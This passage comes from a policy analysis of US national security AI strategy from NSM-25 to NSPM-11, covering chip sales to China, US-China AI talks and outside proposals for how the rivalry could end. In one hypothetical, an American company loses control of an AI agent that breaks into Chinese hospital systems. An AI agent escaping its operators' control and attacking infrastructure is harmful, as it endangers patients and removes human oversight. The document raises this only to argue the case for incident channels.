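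The policy may not last as long as the advantage it is meant to produce. NSM-25 lasted just over nineteen months, and the next president can rescind NSPM-11 as easily. Nguyen wants Congress to write NSPM-11's main elements into law.

### The two memoranda compared

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | American preeminence and leadership on effective global norms | A "decisive and enduring" advantage over adversaries |
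| International governance | A full section, with a strategy due from the State Department | No counterpart |
| Allies | Joint development and use of AI with selected allies | A strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI |
| Testing | Voluntary tests of frontier models before release, led by a Commerce Department institute | Test methods and a test range for the security agencies' own systems |
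| Limits on use | A framework of prohibited and high-impact uses | Three prohibitions, with a governance policy to follow |
| Suppliers | More competition and simpler purchasing | The same, plus termination of contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy |
| Foreign experts | Skilled immigration as a national security priority | No counterpart |
| Follow-up | Annual reports to the President for at least five years | Annual reviews of agencies' guidance, with no end date |

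Trump's new memorandum, NSPM-11, is narrower than Biden's NSM-25, as their lists of recipients show. The White House text of NSM-25 lists the Secretary of Commerce, the ambassador to the United Nations and the head of the foreign aid agency, and Trump's list omits all three. Because Commerce runs the export controls, NSPM-11 is mainly a plan for using American AI, and how far to hold rivals back is left to other documents.

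International governance was half of Biden's standard for success. Trump's memorandum gives the State Department only one task, in section 4(e), and unlike most of the memorandum's other tasks, it has no deadline. The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must then consult the Director and write a strategy for engaging allies and partners against these threats and sharing the findings "as appropriate". Biden, by contrast, had wanted to develop and deploy AI with some allies.

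Section 4(e) also covers foreign "AI governance and policies" that pose a threat to the United States, whereas Biden had treated international rules as something to build with other countries. Chinese laws that give the state access to companies' data would fit the description most naturally. But the wording includes threats to "strategic competitiveness", so it could also cover the European Union's rules for AI companies, which Michael Kratsios has criticised. That would complicate a strategy for sharing such findings with European allies.

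Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes Biden's Framework on prohibited and high-impact uses. The Framework required humans to stay involved in nuclear decisions. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 similarly declares it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons.

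### Continuity or a break?

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect the agencies. Like Biden, Trump kept humans responsible for military AI. He also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, and Horowitz says officials already expected the update. Horowitz's main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to apply the rules on accountability. Rocco welcomed the memorandum even more warmly in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*.

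In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, objects that Trump removed a framework with concrete steps for protecting rights and put nothing comparable in its place. It also criticises a reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional rights.

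Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first, but says the memorandum is as notable for what it keeps, including human accountability and language on civil liberties, as for dropping several layers of review before deployment. It finds the commitments on censorship and surveillance unusually clear, but the means of enforcing them limited.

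Much of this disagreement depends on rules that did not yet exist when the commentators wrote. In section 3(c), Trump gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to write rules for governing AI in security systems, which should match the budget office's rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. The civilian rules, from April 2025, still require tests before deployment, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. If the security rules follow them closely, they would restore some of what EPIC thought was lost, but weak rules would support its criticism.

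Horowitz and EPIC both wrote about how American agencies may use AI, and policy on that subject does show continuity. The break is much clearer in the purpose of the American lead in AI. Nguyen touches on this when he contrasts Biden's push for shared international norms with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. Under NSPM-11, an advantage over adversaries would be enough for success, even without effective global rules.

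### The documents due in September

Trump gave the agencies 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to deliver the governance policy, the revised weapons directive, a plan for computing facilities and the classified annex. Most other tasks, including the purchasing review and common test methods, were due on 3 October.

The administration does not appear to have announced either the annex or the revised directive. The annex is secret, so officials could have finished it without disclosing that. The lack of an announcement is stronger evidence that the directive is unfinished, because the Pentagon published the current version in January 2023, but a new one could be circulating internally. The current version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal expected that the update might relax this requirement for less dangerous systems, while Crowell & Moring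 thought it could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

The annex could name the adversaries and state what the United States wants to be able to do against each. Like Biden's annex, it is unlikely to state the purpose of the whole policy, especially since Trump announced his aim up to three months before the annex was due.

### Science, deterrence and speed

On 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them to speed up research. He placed it within a "race for global technology dominance", but its goals do not depend on what rivals achieve. The department had to identify at least 20 scientific and technological challenges and show within 270 days that its computing platform worked on one of them. It also aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.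 The United States could meet that goal and still fall behind China if Chinese research productivity grew faster.

Trump compared the Genesis Mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in less than three years. In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, he told the Energy Department to use the mission for national security too. The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent for NSPM-11 because, although the bomb gave the United States an enormous military advantage, the American monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

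The National Security Strategy, which the White House published in December 2025, criticised earlier strategies as "laundry lists of wishes or desired end states" that failed to define what the country wanted. Its own aim was for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". Officials could observe whose standards other countries used, but the strategy does not specify how widely American standards must be adopted to meet this aim.

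The Strategy is clearer about why the lead matters. Its section on Asia calls long-term American economic and technological preeminence "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". This supports the deterrence reading of NSPM-11 and identifies a benefit that people outside the United States could also value. The claim is hard to test, because trade or nuclear weapons might contribute as much to a peaceful decade as American AI does. A rival that expected to fall permanently behind might even see a reason to fight sooner.

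In the same document, the White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promised to prevent domination by others. This does not flatly contradict the Action Plan, because dominating an industry is different from ruling other countries. The distinction becomes harder to maintain if foreign governments run their tax offices and hospitals on technology that the US government can withhold. Eleven months after the Action Plan, the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still described the country as in a race "to achieve global dominance".

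Hegseth's AI strategy for the Pentagon, dated 9 January 2026, focuses on speed. He wanted an "AI-first" fighting force, set up seven projects to lead this effort, and told officials to track how quickly the military adopted new systems and manage it accordingly. He expected the AI race to continue for the foreseeable future. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI, "alignment" usually means getting systems to pursue the aims people intend.

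Five months later, Trump required the security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be "steerable, and controllable". Read strictly, this requirement could stop a commander from fielding a powerful model that did not reliably follow instructions. It would delay that model without delaying the pursuit of the advantage. Hegseth's priorities also suggest that officials would face pressure to read the requirement loosely.

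### Thirty days before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government a practical use for an American lead in AI. Under the order, the government asks companies to let it assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron 2026: *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Crowell & Moring says the order also proposed an AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse. The White House said the order was meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation".

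The first two purposes fit the Action Plan's suggestion that a lead gives defenders time to prepare. A browser company might repair its software in 30 days, but a water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment probably could not. If no foreign laboratory can match the model for six months after that, the utility has seven months in all. The third purpose sets no limit on how long the lead should last, because a country can always aim to stay ahead for another year.

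A company that waits 30 days for an assessment also gives foreign competitors that time to catch up, a drawback the Action Plan had been reluctant to accept. By asking for the delay, Trump accepted that a slightly smaller commercial lead could be worthwhile if it made the country safer.

### A new name for the technology

The administration's latest general statement on AI is the September order renaming the technology "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era. Compton reported that the order followed a White House summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord with the administration. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) wrote that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

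Superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, might have given the AI race a defined endpoint, but the new name makes that endpoint less clear. The government now applies the name to a customer-service chatbot, so an official who says that America must win the race to super intelligence could be referring to almost any level of ability. The legal definition, due on 28 November, could restore a threshold if it required some level of ability, but the endpoint would remain unclear if the definition covered everything agencies used to call AI.

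## Do official documents say how the rivalry with China would end?

None of the American strategy documents describes how the rivalry with China would end. They leave room for at least four outcomes, each of which would need a different policy:

- **Permanent exclusion.** China never gets the best American chips or models, and Washington tries to keep it behind indefinitely.
- **Dependence.** Chinese companies keep buying American technology that is a little out of date, and Washington can threaten to cut them off.
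- **A negotiated limit.** Both governments restrict what they build or how they use it, and the United States gives something up to get China's agreement.
- **Coexistence with safeguards.** The competition continues, but the two governments have ways to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis.

Officials have taken steps towards all four, sometimes in the same month. Their decisions on chip sales, talks with Beijing and position at the United Nations show more about what they want than the strategy documents do.

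### Selling chips to a rival

In early 2025 American policy looked like exclusion. The diffusion rule barred exports of advanced chips to China by default, and in April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China within Biden's limits. An H20 has a TPP of 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's, but its fast memory makes it better at running trained models than that figure suggests.

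The administration reversed itself in July and promised Nvidia licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Programs written for Nvidia's chips rely on its software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes time and money. No other official has said so plainly that dependence is a goal. In August Trump called the chip obsolete and confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales, down from the 20 per cent he had first asked for.

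In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which was harder to call obsolete than the H20. It has the same total processing performance as an H100 and nearly seven times that of an H20. Trump said the sales would protect national security, support American jobs and keep America's lead in AI. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and raised the government's share to 25 per cent.

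The Commerce Department set out the terms in January 2026. It would consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. Exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and screen buyers for military links. They could send China at most half as many of any given chip as they sold to American customers.

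The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications. The administration therefore collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

Members of both parties in Congress objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, argued in July 2025 that the H20 was far better than any chip China could mass-produce. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said export controls should be based on national security, not raising revenue. In December a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to impose a 30-month ban on sales of chips better than the H20. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress stop individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales.

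The case for dependence assumes that China will buy the chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. Within days of the H200 decision, David Sacks acknowledged that China seemed to be turning the chips down because it wanted semiconductor independence. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders" while China built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought that industry was "probably many years behind".

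The licences would allow much larger sales. Officials had approved more than 879,000 chips for China. If all were H20s, they would total about 2.1 billion TPP. If all were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion, nearly 18 times what the diffusion rule had allowed a country such as India over three years. American officials have therefore been willing to let China buy a great deal of computing power. Beijing's reluctance to buy has limited sales at least as much as American policy has.

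These sales are hard to reconcile with "unchallenged" dominance. Huawei could make so few AI chips in 2025 that it could probably sell all of them even with Nvidia as a competitor, so each Nvidia chip sold to China mostly added to the computing power of Chinese laboratories that compete with American ones. The argument that sales support American dominance becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows, because Nvidia could then take customers away from Huawei and leave it with less money to improve its chips.

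The policy is closer to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, but the Commerce Department has not published a rule for moving the limit. The January threshold is a fixed number, so Chinese buyers can't tell whether they will be able to order Blackwell chips once American companies have moved on to newer ones.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips tightened this policy without ending it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it remained committed to spreading American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes". Bessent told CNBC that the United States did not want to decouple from China economically. "We just need to de-risk," he said. De-risking means continuing to trade while reducing dependence that a rival could exploit. Chinese officials are also de-risking when they discourage purchases of Nvidia chips.

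### Six meetings

NSM-25 called for guidance on "engaging with competitors", and both administrations talked to China about AI. The two governments never publicly linked these talks to how far ahead the United States should be.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Connection with the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views on risk and safety | China objected to American restrictions, which Washington had refused to negotiate |
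| Lima, November 2024 | Joint statement on human control of nuclear decisions | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | Xi suggested AI as a subject for cooperation | None, though the wider deal suspended an export rule |
| Beijing, May 2026 | General aim of "strategic stability" between the countries | None stated |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | None stated |
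| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Bessent said that competition was a separate matter |

The Geneva talks came closest to discussing the lead. Biden and Xi had agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 to have their experts meet. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side on 14 May 2024. According to the White House (2024) statement, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and called open lines of communication an important part of "responsibly managing competition". PBS reported that the Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

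An American official had ruled out a bargain on that point before the meeting, telling reporters that the talks would not promote joint research and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. China's complaint was about the main tool for keeping it behind, so the Americans had ruled out the most obvious concession they could offer. The newsletter Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus, with no agreement.

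In Lima six months later, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) readout. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, and presented it as proof that they could manage risk while competing, according to a transcript from The American Presidency Project.

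The nuclear statement did not require either side to give up any AI capability. A country can keep a person in charge of its missiles however good or bad its AI models are. That made the statement easy to accept, but it also means the statement offers little evidence of the terms on which either side would accept a limit on AI itself. The readout does not describe any means of checking compliance.

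### A control that Washington did trade

When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, alongside telecom fraud and infectious diseases (Fortune, 2025). The trade deal that followed was about other subjects. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would in effect drop its export controls on rare earths, stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl and end its retaliation against American chip companies.

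In return, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The suspension and the trade truce between the two countries now both run to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Eighteen months after Geneva, the United States did negotiate over a technology control, to secure its supply of rare earths. China controls most of the world's processing of these minerals, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and it had threatened to restrict supply. The deal shows that the United States will relax a control when China offers enough in return, but it left the main chip controls in place and did not require either country to be more careful with AI. None of the published official documents offers to relax controls in return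 for steps on AI safety, such as China accepting inspections or common tests for dangerous models.

### From "strategic stability" to an incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Nuclear strategists use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first. Here the term applies to the whole relationship, and it is the closest the two governments have come to publishing an agreed end-state, since it describes a condition both would maintain. They did not say what it required in AI. Three weeks later, in NSPM-11, Trump promised his security agencies a "decisive and enduring" advantage, which China would find it difficult to regard as stable.

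Suspicion also persisted. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed Michael Kratsios's memo accusing Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI among the frictions around the visit.

The first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. He told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are almost identical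 except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Both passages describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another session due in November, but neither defines an incident.

Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose in a November speech, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the dialogue would protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, and the channel would let either side quickly warn the other about a serious incident. If an American company lost control of an AI agent that then broke into Chinese hospital systems, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A warning within the hour could prevent retaliation if they believed it.

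The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up is beneficial, and it is the simplest form of coexistence with safeguards. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, but it cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

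The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, did not limit any weapons either. The two governments signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles nine years later. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and the United States accepted a freeze that left it with fewer land-based missiles. American leaders negotiated when they no longer expected to stay far ahead. If that pattern holds for AI, a policy of keeping the largest possible lead would postpone serious negotiation for as long as the policy worked.

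### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent called an agreement on military AI one of the major achievements of the trip. In a single interview he described the agreement in several ways: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that a human should take part in launching any major military operation.

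A drone that picks out and attacks a single vehicle by itself would break the strictest version but could comply with the weakest if a general had ordered the operation. The Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be compatible with the weaker versions but might not satisfy the strictest.

The Chinese account also differs. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, and that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It mentions no agreement about military decisions. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, which could give the commitment a fixed wording. Until then, the commitment is best treated as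 a principle that an American minister reported, in terms loose enough for both armed forces to accept.

Bessent said this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Sullivan had separated safeguards from competition in much the same way after Lima. For both men, safeguards make an open-ended competition less dangerous, and the competition continues whether or not the safeguards work.

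Each government has also suspected that limits on AI would favour the other. Before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese officials and state-backed media accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of using similar warnings to secure an American advantage. Both sides have since softened their language. A limit would still need inspections or other evidence strong enough to overcome this suspicion, and the published results of the talks include none.

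### Rules for everyone

The Trump administration has been more willing to make commitments to China alone than to join rules for all countries. The Action Plan proposed countering Chinese influence in international bodies. On 24 September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate said the UN was exceeding its mandate. The panel assesses evidence and cannot regulate anyone, so the United States was objecting to more than binding rules.

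Trump did make one proposal that, if it worked, would place lasting limits on both China and the United States that others could check. In his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, he offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors. The limits would cover what people do with biology, though, and would not affect competition in AI.

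Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Eleven days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the proposal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

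The White House does not appear to have responded publicly in the first days after the speech. Trump's recent statements suggest that it would object to some parts of the Compact more than others. He has accepted human involvement in military decisions, at least as Bessent describes it, and a channel for sharing news of incidents with China. He would find independent checks harder to accept, because the government's own assessments of new models are voluntary and an outside body would have to examine American companies. The Compact's form could be as much of an obstacle as its content, even if it is not legally binding.

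### China's answer to "dominance"

Chinese officials reject talk of dominance and present China as the champion of shared access to AI. Three days after the White House published the Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called for countries to govern AI together, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that the ministry also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway".

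This position suits a country that is behind, since open access would help it catch up. It also gives Beijing something to offer countries that resent American conditions on chips. It does not show that China would share its lead if it had one.

### What a lead of months allows

American companies had the three highest-ranked models in the world on 18 November 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best model whose weights anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, which had published them two weeks earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

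A gap of that size makes it very hard to exclude China from any particular capability. If the gap is still about seven months, Chinese laboratories will match today's best American models in the summer of 2027. They may then publish the weights, and any government could run the models without permission from Washington or Beijing. Export controls might lengthen the gap and give defenders more time to prepare. But to exclude China permanently, American officials would have to keep finding ways to lengthen it, and China has rarely been more than a year behind.

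Dependence on American models is no more promising, because China already makes good models and gives some of them away. If Bessent is right that China's chip industry is many years behind, chips are the one layer where Washington could still hold a lasting advantage over Chinese buyers. But they are also the layer where Beijing is working hardest to stop needing American products.

A short gap between American and Chinese models has advantages for negotiating a limit. China has advanced models of its own, so its restraint would matter to the United States, and a limit that only American companies accepted would protect the world for only a few months. The United States can also offer chips, but they will be a weaker inducement once Huawei can supply what Chinese laboratories need. American officials therefore have a reason to decide what they would want in exchange while China still wants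 the chips.

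## Why do the documents say so little about what follows a secured lead, and does it matter?

Several people behind these policies have since left government and talked about them at length. Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI and worked on NSM-25. Jake Sullivan ran the process that produced it. Dean Ball was the organising author of the Action Plan, according to Statecraft, an interview series on how government works. Their later statements and actions make some explanations of the missing end-state more likely than others.

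### Orders to agencies

The simplest explanation is that a presidential memorandum is the wrong place to look for plans beyond a secured lead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan described NSM-25 as a set of directives to agencies that were adopting AI too slowly. Agencies can carry out an order to buy models faster whether or not the President has decided what he wants from China in 2035.

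If that were the whole explanation, the answer would appear in some other text. The most likely place is the National Security Strategy, which sets out a president's aims for the whole government, but the 2025 edition does not specify how far American technology and standards should spread. Sullivan's 2022 speech on chips was not an order, so he could have said how large a lead would be enough, but he did not. A directive can also describe an end-state, as President Bush's directive on the Gulf War did.

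About six weeks after leaving office, Buchanan said on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that export controls could slow China down and create a lead. He said that "ideally, in my view" the United States would use that lead for safety and coordination, possibly with China, rather than rush ahead. That single sentence is clearer than anything in NSM-25 about the purpose of a lead, and it would have fitted easily into the memorandum. His qualification suggests that he was giving a personal preference and that the administration had not agreed on it.

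Late in 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he emphasised a different use. He said that a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and that a country which wastes it gets "zero points". He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use that time to adopt AI. He feared a repeat of what happened with the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used to better effect at the start of the Second.

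These two uses of a lead can conflict. A laboratory that is six months ahead uses up its lead if it spends six months on safety tests, whereas an army can learn to use today's models while the laboratories keep working at full speed. NSM-25 called for both safety testing and faster adoption but did not specify how much of the lead to give up for testing.

### What officials discussed in secret

Part of the answer may be classified. Both national security memoranda have secret annexes. Sullivan has also said that in 2022 he brought agencies together in the White House Situation Room to plan for the possible outcomes of an AI arms race with China. The results remain classified, but according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, the possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars and included the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

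Officials did think about how the race might turn out, but they were planning how the government should respond to events, not choosing the outcome it wanted. Sullivan also said that every scenario assumed the export controls would continue. He had not considered that a later administration might relax them, which he called perhaps a failure of imagination. The exercise therefore probably did not produce criteria for lifting them.

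It seems unlikely that the documents are vague about the desired outcome in order to keep a rival guessing. The United States has long used ambiguity this way over Taiwan, declining to say whether it would fight to defend the island so that neither Beijing nor Taipei can count on the answer. But there it is open about the outcome it wants, a peaceful resolution, and vague only about what it would do. In AI policy, the Commerce Department publishes its methods down to the processing power of a chip, while the desired outcome is left open.

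Vagueness is more useful in domestic politics. Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. People who would rank the goals differently can all support "leadership". When the Commerce Department withdrew its draft chip rule in March 2026, a former official blamed disagreement inside the administration. That explanation fits Mallaby's account better than the idea of a secret plan.

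### A "chronic condition"

Sullivan does not expect the contest to end. He sees competition as a "chronic condition" of relations with China that no grand bargain can resolve, according to the notes to his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He wants the two countries to "compete like hell" with enough guardrails to prevent a conflict. Buchanan also expects the contest to last. He told ChinaTalk that cutting China off from chips was only the beginning of a competition over who builds the best models, who sells them to the world and whose security agencies use them well.

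This explanation is well supported for the Biden documents, since it comes from Sullivan, who oversaw them. It does not show that describing an end-state was impossible, because maintaining Sullivan's guardrails could itself be one, and NSM-25 could have listed the guardrails he thought necessary.

The explanation fits President Trump's officials less well, because they speak of a race and of victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) records Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A race that somebody wins must have a finish, but the slogan leaves out where it is and what the winner gets. Trump also insisted that the United States was already leading and would continue to do so, which sounds more like Sullivan's chronic condition.

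### Sudden power or gradual spread

Officials also disagree about what effects AI will have. If the first country to build a superintelligent system could overpower every other country within months, how to use that power would be the most urgent question in government. If AI instead spreads gradually, as electricity did, the leading country may never reach a point where it has to decide what to do with its lead.

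*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the sudden version would require a leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is very hard to coerce.

American officials have held different views about AGI. Buchanan told Klein that he expected something close to AGI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. Sullivan planned for it as a distinct possibility, but found questions about superintelligence "too imponderable at the moment". David Sacks thought that fears of a single runaway model had proved wrong. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the Action Plan, published eight months later,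 did not mention AGI.

That omission does not mean everyone who worked on the plan thought the idea was far-fetched. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier model policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

People with different expectations of AI could agree on export controls. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not depend on any assumption about AGI, and that officials had justified them partly by the use of such chips in nuclear weapons work and cryptography. An official who expected superintelligence in 2027 and one who expected better logistics software could both support the controls, but they would have had much more trouble agreeing on what the lead was supposed to achieve. This disagreement and the belief in an endless contest explain more of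 what the documents leave out than secrecy does.

Timing made it easier to leave the question open. In the edited transcript of *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein complained to Buchanan that people called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in history and then became vague about what to do. Buchanan answered that his team had laid a foundation for its successors. He asked for "intellectual humility" and saw nothing inconsistent in expecting the technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027, which is now less than a month away, or 2028. His successors then wrote a plan for "near-term execution".

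### Two proposals that name an outcome

People outside government have been more specific. In October 2024, the month of NSM-25, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "Machines of Loving Grace". In one passage he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries found it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up and democracies seemed to have no serious rival.

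*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects rivals to behave very differently. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that if any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say the leading powers are already in this position. Countries would meanwhile use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and keep its most dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors.

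| Question | Amodei | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What condition do they seek? | Democracies hold a lasting upper hand | No state can dominate the others through AI |
| How would they measure success? | No figure, but observers could see adversaries accept the offer | Nobody attempts a bid for dominance, though it would be hard to prove that deterrence was the reason |
| What is the lead for? | Deterring adversaries and rewarding supporters | Prosperity and ordinary military strength |
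| What place do others have? | Supporters share the benefits, and adversaries stay isolated until they accept the terms | Rivals keep the power to stop one another and have a common interest in denying AI weapons to rogue actors |
| What would end the policy? | Adversaries give up competing | Nothing specific, since deterrence has to last as long as a bid for dominance is possible |

Amodei addresses the question that the official documents avoid most, what a rival could do to end the contest. His answer may also be the most dangerous part of the proposal. Katzke and Futerman cite his phrase "eternal 1991" as the kind of language that would give Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to fear for their security. Such leaders might risk a limited attack on American data centres before the decisive system was ready, because afterwards it would be too late.

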